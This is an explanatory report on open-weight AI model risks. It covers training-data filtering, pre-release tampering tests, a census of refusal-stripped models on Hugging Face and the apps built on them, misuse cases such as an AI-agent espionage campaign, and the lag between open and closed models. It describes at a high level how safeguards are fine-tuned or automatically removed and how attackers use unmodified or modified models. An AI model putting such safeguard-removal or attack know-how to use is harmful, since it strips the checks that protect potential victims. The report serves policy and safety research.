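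It is also uncertain whether the results will hold for leading models. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens, a small fraction of what leading developers use, and only until the unfiltered version got half the questions right on a four-choice biology test. A larger model might piece together dangerous knowledge from scattered harmless facts, but early evidence suggests otherwise. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Rathi and Radford found that filtering lowered performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models than in smaller ones. However, their largest model had only 1.8 billion weights, and Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI found the filtering it applied to gpt-oss ineffective.

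How well filtering works also seems to depend on the subject. It has worked best when developers removed a whole field of science or engineering, and less well on niche topics or general tendencies such as offensive language. It may not be practical for hacking, because a model needs much the same knowledge to find and fix a software flaw as to exploit one, and few developers would publish a model that can't write code.

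The case for filtering training data may be strongest in biology, where developers of specialised models already do it. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi. Chatbot developers can probably leave out detailed virology more easily than programming, although some researchers would miss it.

The evidence for filtering comes from a fairly small group of researchers. Casper co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, *TamperBench* and the survey of open problems that compares these defences, so the three papers are not independent assessments. But the result makes sense given how the other defences fail, because fine-tuning easily restores knowledge only when it is still in the model.

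### Attacking a model before release

A developer that can't prevent tampering can still test what tampering would produce. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI reported that the altered version performed worse than o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields, and did not advance much beyond the open-weight models already available. These results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

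This kind of test addresses the problem that Dombrowski and colleagues identified, because it measures what a model can do once it stops refusing. The attacker in the test tries to add skills to the model as well as remove its refusals. If the results are bad, the developer can still withhold the weights.

A worst-case test still depends on how hard the testers try. OpenAI has more expertise and computing power than most criminal groups, so its attempt is a reasonable guide to what they could do soon after release, but a weaker guide to what a state could do, or what anyone could do a few years later with better methods. Casper and colleagues point out that a small amount of fine-tuning and longer reasoning can raise a model's abilities well above what its developer advertised. Weights published in 2025 will still be available when people discover the next such improvement, which the original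 test could not have included.

Comparing a new model with existing ones also has a weakness. If each developer publishes a model because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, the small increases can add up to a large one, though no single release looks like the cause. OpenAI also compares models with a fixed danger level, which guards against this better as long as the company doesn't raise that level.

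Few other developers appear to test this way. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight language models released between January and October 2025. Six reports mentioned removing unsafe material from training data, some only in a sentence or two. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Only OpenAI reported a test of harmful fine-tuning. Developers may do more than they publish, and Casper and colleagues did not assess the quality of the work. Still, a user who relied on these reports would know almost nothing about how the other nine families behave after tampering.

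### What a developer can promise

A developer can accurately describe how a model behaves on the day of publication, what the developer tried to keep out of the training data, and what its own testers got out of the model by attacking it. Outsiders mostly have to trust the claim about training data. Cryptographic methods could in principle prove that a developer had left out certain data, but Casper and colleagues say such proofs currently need far too much computing power for models with billions of weights.

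Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can only make this harder. They aren't sure that current defences make it hard enough to matter. Even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and it is unclear how much the need to collect suitable training text would hinder an attacker.

Making safeguards harder to remove can still stop some people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says many users will probably lack the skill or motivation to remove them, and describes highly motivated attackers as the greater concern. But once one capable person removes the safeguards and shares the modified model, others only need to download it.

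The same report warns that attackers may also use open-weight models to look for flaws in similar closed ones. They can study their own copy for as long as they like without a provider watching, then try what they learn on the closed model.

Developers who want firmer control have to withhold something. Some don't release the weights of their most capable models. Others could first offer a model through a service, to see how people misuse it before deciding whether to publish the weights. Casper and colleagues also discuss running some of a model's layers on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's. The user then can't run the whole model independently, but the constant exchange between the two machines slows it down. Attackers can also rebuild small hidden parts fairly easily, and researchers don't yet know how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold to prevent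 this.

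## How many modified copies exist, and who uses them?

People have published thousands of language models with their refusals removed, along with more than twice as many repackaged copies of them. The most detailed count, a census by 10a Labs, covers Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. Researchers know much less about who runs these models and why. The best-documented harm involves modified image models. Documented hacking campaigns mostly involved ordinary AI services, or models that nobody has shown to be modified.

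### What the census counted

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, that people use when publishing models that don't refuse requests. It also collected everything from 15 accounts it already knew to be prolific. This produced 17,727 candidate *repositories*, the pages where people post their files. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted the candidates into categories and rejected 30% as irrelevant.

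Of the 12,360 repositories left, 3,471 were originals, in which someone had deliberately weakened a model's refusals. Another 8,164 were redistributions, in which someone had repackaged an existing refusal-stripped model, usually in quantised form. The rest were 547 blends of several models and 178 harmful datasets.

10a Labs found an average of 2.4 redistributions for each original modified model. If one person removes a model's refusals and posts the result, that counts as an original. If someone else makes a smaller version for laptops and a third person converts it for Apple computers, those count as two redistributions, although all three repositories contain essentially the same model.

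The people who remove refusals and the people who repackage the results are mostly different. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had published their own modified models, and only 24% of them also repackaged models. Of the 1,055, 61% had published a single model. Repackaging is far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of all repackaged models. The largest, which takes requests from users and partly automates the work, posted 36%. Another of the three describes itself as part of the same team, so one team may have posted about 40%.

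No human checked GPT-5's sorting, and 10a Labs did not measure how often it was wrong. If it misplaced 5% of the candidates, nearly 900 repositories would be in the wrong category. The search also missed models whose descriptions don't say that refusals were removed, and anything on private servers or Chinese platforms. The true number of refusal-stripped models is therefore probably higher than the census total, though nobody can say by how much. Collecting everything from 15 prolific accounts may have made the biggest producers look more dominant than they are.

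### A sharp rise after November 2025

In November 2025, an automated tool for removing refusals became available. Before that, removing them required some knowledge of a model's inner workings. People published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the tool became available and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. In that later period, the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

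The tool probably explains much of the increase, but perhaps not all of it. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period, people made about 180 models a month with the tool and more than 150 a month in other ways, and even the second figure is well above 89. Some of those 150 may also have come from the tool, since 21% of originals include no indication of how they were made. The 89 is also an average over almost two years, so output may already have been higher by the autumn of 2025.

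The modified models are not necessarily becoming more capable as their number grows. About 41% of the repositories contain models with 3 to 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop. Chinese models were the starting point for 1% of new repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and the share has since stayed close to half. Most of these Chinese models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen. 10a Labs attributes the change to Qwen's popularity, not to a preference for Chinese models, and several of the most productive accounts still work mainly with Western ones.

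### Why other counts differ

10a Labs cites two earlier counts from 2025, one by Sokhansanj and one by Lin and colleagues. Two more appeared in autumn 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports the number of models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* gives a much higher figure from Tech Against Terrorism.

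| Source | What it counted on Hugging Face | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Models from repositories that matched a keyword search | 2025 | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | Models that an algorithm identified, starting from a small sample | 2025 | About 11,000 |
| 10a Labs | Originals, redistributions, blends and datasets | January 2024 to March 2026 | 12,360, of which 3,471 originals |
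| Stokel-Walker | Models with tags for missing safeguards | July 2026 | Over 6,500 |
| CBS News, from Tech Against Terrorism | Repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards | Autumn 2026 | Over 29,000 |

These figures can't be read as a trend. The July count is more recent than the census total but lower, probably because many people describe a model as uncensored without adding a tag. Growth at the known rate can't explain the jump to 29,000. New uploads peaked at 1,077 a month in early 2026, and at that pace the census total would have reached only about 20,000 by the autumn. Either uploads sped up again or Tech Against Terrorism searched more broadly.

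All five counts include many copies of the same models, so none gives the number of distinct refusal-stripped models. The counts also depend on what people claim about their models. Sokhansanj found that models of this kind complied with only 74.1% of unsafe requests.

### Does taking down the original help?

10a Labs concludes that taking down originals does little to reduce the supply, because repackaged copies remain available after the original is removed, some of them on services that Hugging Face does not control.

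This is convincing for models with many copies, but the number of copies varies widely around the average of 2.4. Other accounts redistributed one producer's 192 originals about 1,800 times, an average of more than nine times each. The remaining 3,279 originals had about 6,400 redistributions, just under two each on average, and some may have had none. If a model has only two copies and both came from the same account, removing that account and the original producer's would clear the model from the site.

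10a Labs also did not measure what happens after a takedown. One of the three biggest redistributors, with 936 repackaged models, disappeared from Hugging Face after the census ended. 10a Labs says copies of those models persist elsewhere but does not report how many it found. A fairly simple test would be to list every copy of a few hundred models, wait for some of the originals to disappear, and check how many of their copies could still be downloaded a month later.

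The evidence of reposting is better for image models. Under pressure from payment processors, the model-sharing site Civitai banned models designed to recreate real people's likenesses. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face later removed some similar tools after press investigations, but Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that many others were still there in June 2026.

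Removing every copy of a refusal-stripped language model wouldn't be a lasting solution either, because the developer's original weights would still be public and anyone could remove the refusals again. Tech Against Terrorism found refusal-stripped versions of popular models online less than three days after the models' release, and in one case less than a day after.

Takedowns could still make these models harder to find. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that it was "not altogether helpful" for everyone to have access to them through Hugging Face. 10a Labs suggests that measures that affect the few large redistributors would achieve more than pursuing a thousand producers. That is plausible in the short run, but repackaging is easy to automate and others could take it over.

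### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched GitHub to find out how people use refusal-stripped models. It identified 1,643 applications that include, recommend or default to such a model. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were security tools and 16% were document-processing programs. Another 92 applications were for sexual role-play or stories.

New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The growth began several months before the automated removal tool appeared, around the time a service for installing models with a single command became well established. About 43% of the applications mention that service, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of refusal-stripped models, which the service offers by default, is used in 30% of the applications. Developers evidently choose what is easy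 to install, so many of the thousands of models in the census may have hardly any users.

10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious. These include tools for hacking, fraud and writing malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which may be offensive without being criminal. Only nine of the 1,643 were dedicated malware generators.

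The 411 applications show that some people openly advertise harmful purposes, but they don't show how many attacks, if any, people carried out with them. In total, the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. That is an average of seven each, and many were probably small personal projects. But criminal groups have little reason to publish their tools, so the most harmful applications may not be on GitHub.

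Many people have ordinary reasons for wanting a model that doesn't refuse. *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs* (Tom's Hardware) describes a popular YouTuber's version of a small Qwen model, meant to search the web and manage its owner's email and calendar in private. He used an automated tool to remove the model's refusals, but says he drew the line at harm to oneself or others. The developer of one such tool told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals "turns a model into an answering machine" and nothing more.

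In June 2026, Hugging Face listed a figure of 437,000, apparently downloads, for one of the most popular models modified to remove its refusals, which has 8 billion weights. Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model, because one person or automated system may download the same file many times, and one copy can serve a whole group. They also don't show what anyone asked the model.

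Some customers pay to use modified models through an online service instead of downloading them. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned a model with its refusals removed from a well-known producer and sells access to such models through its service, charging as little as $0.20 per million input tokens. Unlike someone who only publishes a file, the company could keep records of what its customers do. Hobbyists later made 73 repackaged versions of the commissioned model.

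### Image models and child abuse material

In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This finding does not include the number of images or offenders.

People can modify an image model to add a capability as well as to remove a safeguard. The models that 404 Media found, for instance, were designed to reproduce a particular person's likeness. The image itself is the abuse material, so the harm requires no further skill or equipment, whereas someone who gets a language model to describe an attack still has to carry it out.

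This kind of misuse is probably also easier to detect than misuse involving text, because investigators can find the images online or on a seized computer, sometimes together with the model that made them. A fraudulent email looks much the same whether a model with its refusals removed, a commercial chatbot or a person wrote it.

### The espionage campaign that used DeepSeek

The largest recent hacking case is often cited as an example of the danger from open-weight models. CrowdStrike, an American security company, describes the operation in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) and attributes it to Vapor Panda, its name for a group linked to China. The operation began on 17 October. Over 11 days, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecom companies and American semiconductor and defence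 firms.

*China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) describes an operation in which a person chose the targets and stepped in at important decisions, while AI agents planned the work, issued commands and tried another route when one failed. The agents used familiar techniques, but they could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 for a human operator.

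The number of victims is uncertain. CrowdStrike told Kapko it had moderate confidence that about 70% of the targets, or roughly 140, were confirmed or probable compromises. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) found no confirmation from governments or victims in the accounts it examined.

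There is no public evidence that the group had modified DeepSeek. CrowdStrike's summary refers to "DeepSeek and another commercial LLM", and Kapko's account mentions no changes to either model. The word "commercial" suggests that the attackers may have been paying customers, but DeepSeek also publishes weights, so they could have run their own copy. The software that coordinated the agents could have worked either way. *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, from iTnews, explains that it can connect to models from Anthropic or OpenAI, or to any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface. Programs for running a downloaded model often provide the same interface. The campaign is therefore good evidence that hackers can use a DeepSeek model effectively, but not that they needed an unsafe copy.

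The hackers may have had little reason to make a modified copy, since removing DeepSeek's refusals gains them nothing if the standard version already does what they want. Charles Li, chief analyst at the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, calls DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails" in The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. TeamT5 says that state-linked Chinese groups have more than doubled their attacks since they started using AI for routine tasks and for developing malware. Researchers also said that hackers like being able to customise DeepSeek, so some may well be modifying it.

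The same hackers also use closed American models. Li said Western models were highly sought after but took much more effort to misuse. Another Taiwanese firm, CyCraft, found that a company selling hacking software had consulted ChatGPT while trying to decrypt a stolen message database. Deepwatch describes an espionage campaign that used a DeepSeek model for reasoning and Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out commands, so it counts as misuse of both open and closed models.

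The case closest to uncontrolled local use is a smaller campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The language model ran on the attackers' own server, according to Help Net Security's summary of findings by Kaspersky, a Russian security company. The attackers first broke in by hand, then installed an AI agent and took over administrator accounts within three to four days of installing it. If the model's weights were on that server, no provider could have seen the requests or closed an account. Help Net Security does not report which model it was or whether anyone had modified it.

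### What local use leaves unseen

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much AI misuse involves modified copies. CrowdStrike told Kapko that it had seen about 45 attacks using AI agents in September and, by the time he wrote, 126 in October, but he does not break them down by model.

The public record is bound to overrepresent misuse of AI services, because their providers can search their logs for it and publish what they find. When someone runs a model on their own computer, the only evidence is usually the resulting email or intrusion. TeamT5's researchers said they couldn't always identify the model used, even when they knew who was behind an attack.

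Much of the available detail comes from the attackers' mistakes. Vapor Panda's control server sometimes exposed its files and the agents' transcripts, and CrowdStrike recovered them that way. CyCraft learned about the ChatGPT case from a publicly accessible drive containing thousands of screenshots. More careful groups might be using models with their refusals removed without anyone knowing.

Recorded cases can understate the share of attackers who use modified copies if investigators detect these attackers less often than those who use ordinary services. In a hypothetical example, 100 attackers use ordinary services and another 100 run modified copies on their own machines. If investigators detect 30 of the first group and 3 of the second, services will account for 91% of recorded cases, even though only half the attackers use them.

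But a lack of evidence doesn't show that hidden misuse is common. Attackers have good reasons to prefer a hosted service, where they can use more capable models without owning the hardware to run them. Researchers told The Straits Times in August that they had not yet seen an attack using Kimi K3, an open-weight model more powerful than DeepSeek's, and thought it was too expensive for hackers to run.

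Modified models will help with terrorism-related requests, but researchers have found little sign that terrorists use them. Tech Against Terrorism's latest test covered more than 130 models, and every model whose refusals had been removed failed it. The test measured whether a model supplied what the researchers asked for, not whether someone could act on the answer. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the organisation found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models. Such evidence would probably have to come from a seized computer, because a person planning an attack with a downloaded model may leave no record anywhere else.

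## How quickly do capable models reach actors outside the rules?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones. This *lag* is the time between when a capability first appears in a leading closed model and when it appears in a model outside the developer's control. Nearly all the estimates are for open-weight models, because outsiders can test those. Some actors train their own models instead of waiting for someone to publish weights, and doing so gets cheaper every year, while a thief who takes a leading model's weights has no lag.

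### Counting back to a match

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures its lag by finding the first publicly available closed model to score as high on an index that combines many tests. That model, Claude Fable 5.1, had come out 64 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared, and it reached 93 days by 3 December. A model's lag is therefore smallest on the day it is released. On the same index, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release and Kimi K3 was 95.

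A short time lag doesn't mean that a model's score is close to the leader's. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes the same distinction for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a related index, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, but the leading closed model already had 60.

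The research organisation Epoch AI avoids the release-day problem by repeating the comparison for every day of a period and averaging the results. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found an average lag of four months on its own index. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The four-month lag depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Test scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the results. It counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. If the open-weight model must instead have the higher score on the index itself, the lag grows to six months.

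Epoch AI also found that the average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes about seven months. Six months is probably a better summary of these data than four.

### One model, several lags

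Two government bodies have tested GLM-5.2, and their results show how much the measured lag depends on the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, July 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5 when models had to attack simulated company networks, planning and carrying out a long series of steps by themselves. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it used far fewer networks than short tasks.

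The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 on software engineering, science and mathematics as well as hacking. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking, as AISI did on the short tasks. Overall, it rates the model level only with the older GPT-5.2. The table compares these results with yaroslavvb's and with Z.ai's own claim about coding.

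| Measure | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, according to Z.ai | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Two months at most |
| General index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking tests combined (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All subjects combined (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

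AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months comes from GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI warns that the estimate doesn't support conclusions about other abilities, so it shouldn't be applied to biology, for example. CAISI's results support the warning, since the same model was two months further behind overall than on hacking.

The trend also depends on the measure. AISI found that the lag on hacking, which was six to ten months for most of 2025, had narrowed. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew slightly over roughly the same period. Epoch AI's separate estimate for hacking, published in October 2026 in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The two organisations used different tests, so this doesn't show that the lag has widened since AISI's report.

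Older models give even more contradictory results. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, the same model reached GPT-4's level more than a year after GPT-4 came out.

### Practising for the test

Developers know which public tests people use to compare models, and they can train models for those tests. The questions and answers may also end up in the training data by accident. Either way, a model can score better on a public test than on similar work it has not seen.

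CAISI's coding results look like an example. GLM-5.2 scored close to GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a public test (75% to 81%), but far behind it on PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote (42% to 78%). Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was better at coding than Claude Opus 4.7, but on PortBench it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6.

Practice may not explain the whole difference. PortBench tests how well models rewrite a program in another programming language, which is a different skill from fixing faults in existing software, and GLM-5.2 may be worse at it. Tests can also become too easy to show how far one model lags behind another. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

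*How far behind are open models* makes a broader comparison between results from public tests and results from a separate set of private ones, and also concludes that public tests understate the gap, by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate it, because the people who run them often use an outside company to host the open-weight model, and a poor installation can lower its scores. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published results.

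Doubling Epoch AI's four-month figure to about eight months would probably go too far, because its index already includes some private tests.

### Models that nobody outside can test

Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and Epoch AI leaves out models with too few public test results. Leading developers sometimes withhold their best model from general release for months, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. A capability may therefore exist well before researchers start counting, which would make the measured lag too short.

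A Chinese developer also has its new model before it publishes the weights, and may never publish them. The lag for open-weight models is the delay before everyone can get a capability, but a rival company or government could have it earlier.

Estimates for China differ from estimates for open-weight models, though people often treat them as the same. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and campaigns on AI risk, says that China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, but it doesn't explain how it got this figure. The figure is close to CAISI's six months for GLM-5.2, but it covers China's models whether or not anyone can download them.

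### What the best open-weight models can do

The danger depends on what the models can do as well as how many months they lag. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that DeepSeek-R1 caused a sensation in January 2025, but that nobody used it for economically valuable work. By contrast, they consider the 2026 open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the programming tasks that have made Anthropic so much money.

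According to CBS News, Moonshot concedes that Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but claims that it beat two of them at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking skills in July. One test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it access and directed it to. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real one would usually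 be harder to attack.

The other test used 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. The most serious kind of attack lets an intruder run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never managed this, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind the leaders when its weights came out, so a model can be close to them in general and still be much weaker at something dangerous.

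Software makers often publish the fix for a security flaw before the update reaches users, and a skilled attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3, released in August, a month after Kimi K3, did this for six releases of the Firefox browser. The model produced attacks that work when the victim clicks a single link, for roughly $1,000 each. This is a more practical demonstration than a test score because Firefox is widely used software.

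### Capability gets cheaper

Capable models also spread without anyone publishing weights, because the cost of training a model to a given level of capability keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how this lets more actors afford that level and gives those who already spend heavily a better model for the same money.

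Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today, and a group that ignores safety rules has $1 million. If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it is:

cost = $100 million ÷ *r*ᵗ

The group can afford the capability once *r*ᵗ reaches 100, which happens after:

*t* = ln(100) ÷ ln(*r*)

If the cost falls threefold a year, it is about $33 million after one year, $11 million after two, $3.7 million after three and $1.2 million after four. The group has to wait 4.2 years at that rate, or 2.6 years if the cost falls sixfold a year.

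Threefold a year is probably a cautious rate. Up to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, before counting any fall in the price of computing.

Two models in Epoch AI's data fit this rate. By its estimates, OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. DeepSeek used less than a sixth of that to train V3, which came out 21 months later and scored higher on Epoch AI's index. Between these two models, the number of calculations needed to reach GPT-4's score fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year. This is only one pair of models, though, and DeepSeek may have reduced the computation it needed by training on American models' answers.

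The formula assumes that a small group knows the latest methods, has suitable data and skilled staff, and succeeds on its first attempt. So a group with exactly $1 million would probably wait longer than the formula suggests.

The leaders also benefit from falling costs. At the threefold rate, a developer still spending $100 million in 4.2 years can train a model that would cost $10 billion today. By then the small group has caught up with today's leading model, but is as far behind the new one as before. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that the biggest spenders will therefore usually discover dangerous capabilities first, and can prepare defences before others catch up. The lead helps only if they do prepare, because a better model elsewhere does not by itself stop someone whose model is good enough for a particular crime.

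Using a model is getting cheaper too. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. AISI calculated that hacking tasks both models always solved cost an average of $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, so part of the difference may come from profit margins or subsidies rather than efficiency.

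### What publication and theft do to the delay

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the group in the example only needs to download them and find somewhere to run them. It no longer has to train a model, so its 4.2-year wait ends on the day of publication. The three to seven months that researchers measure is how long another company takes to build a comparable model and publish its weights.

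A theft removes even those months of delay, and the thief may have the capability before the public does, since developers test and use models internally before release. For example, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 57% on CAISI's version of the Chrome test, while Kimi K3 scored 32% in the joint evaluation in July. The two runs weren't identical, but GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one and 24% in the other, a much smaller difference than the 25-point gap between Mythos and K3. A thief who had taken Mythos in April would have had at least three months with a capability that no open-weight model in these tests came close to.

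### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

Chinese developers make most of the leading open-weight models, so how soon capable models reach actors outside the rules depends heavily on how many chips those developers can get. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and cites an estimate that this gap alone should put Chinese models 13 months behind. American and Dutch export rules prevent Chinese manufacturers from buying the machines that make the best chips, and American rules also restrict the fast memory those chips need.

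Chinese companies get around part of the shortage. This year they bought more than a million graphics cards meant for games and design, which are just weak enough to escape the export rules. Others smuggle chips or, more often, rent them in foreign data centres. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data to the rented machines over the internet could have taken months.

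Renting has since become harder. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays reports that the US government has tightened its rules on foreign data centres, that the region now has spare capacity, and that Z.ai has postponed releases for lack of advanced chips. The article suggests that chip shortages and better defences against distillation could increase China's lag to nine months, but it gives no calculation. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on Raschka's index when Moonshot released its weights in November. That isn't strong evidence against the forecast, because Moonshot may have done most of the training before the new rules took effect.

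Developers can also make progress without repeating the most expensive stage of training. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2 and says that it uses the same base model and that all the gains came from later training (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). A company with a good base model can therefore keep improving it for a while with fewer chips, and so can others if the model's weights are public.

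The effect of distillation is harder to assess because nobody has measured it directly. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, that distillation closes about half of the gap between American and Chinese models, as if Chinese companies had four times as many chips. The two figures are consistent, because making up a sixteenfold shortage of chips would take two fourfold increases. If the estimate were right and distillation stopped completely, the lag might grow from six and a half months towards 13.

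Copying may also work better for some abilities than for others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation explains why Kimi K3 did poorly on the Chrome flaws. This would make sense if the closed models refused to write exploits for such flaws, leaving copiers few examples to learn from.

Developers could also stop publishing their best weights. Alibaba offers its larger Qwen 4 model only as a service, although it built much of its reputation on open-weight models. If all the Chinese developers did the same, the best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison would be Amazon's Ergo, which was released on 1 December and was 177 days behind on 3 December. The lag would be about six months instead of three, as long as Amazon or someone else kept publishing. Chinese companies and their government would still have the unpublished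 models, and weights that had already been published would remain available to everyone.

The lag can shrink when the leading developers slow down, even if the followers don't speed up. If the leaders paused for three months and the followers carried on, the gap would narrow by the progress the followers could make in that time without new closed models to copy.

### The same lag with a more dangerous model

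AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before everyone has a comparable model without safeguards. In 2023 the lag mattered little, because the model everyone could get after the wait could not do much harm. Even if the lag stayed at six months for years, it would be a much more serious problem if that model could break into well-defended companies.

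If the lag stays the same, faster progress in the leading models also means that each new group of users gets a bigger increase in capability at once, and defenders have no extra time to prepare for it. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the leading models improve by 7 points in six months. Epoch AI found that models without step-by-step reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, or 3 points in six months.

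How long defenders need depends on what they are defending. A browser maker can send a fix to most users within weeks, but a hospital may keep using the same equipment for a decade, and developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes far longer than six months. A lag long enough to fix browsers may therefore be too short to protect against a biological weapon.

AISI also warns against assuming the lag will stay the same. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI has seen since it began testing in 2023. The open-weight models in its July report had caught up with closed models from before those jumps, which AISI says doesn't predict whether later open-weight models will make the same jumps.

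## What can someone do with an unsafe copy, and what limits them?

Someone with an unsafe copy still needs a machine that can run it, and many crimes also take practical skill and materials. A hobbyist's laptop can run only a small model, whereas a government that stole a leading model could run thousands of instances of it at once. Many criminals lack the money their plans require, and some now run models on hijacked accounts and servers so that the owners pay.

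### From one laptop to a thousand agents

The weights have to fit in the machine's memory, and the space they need is easy to work out:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

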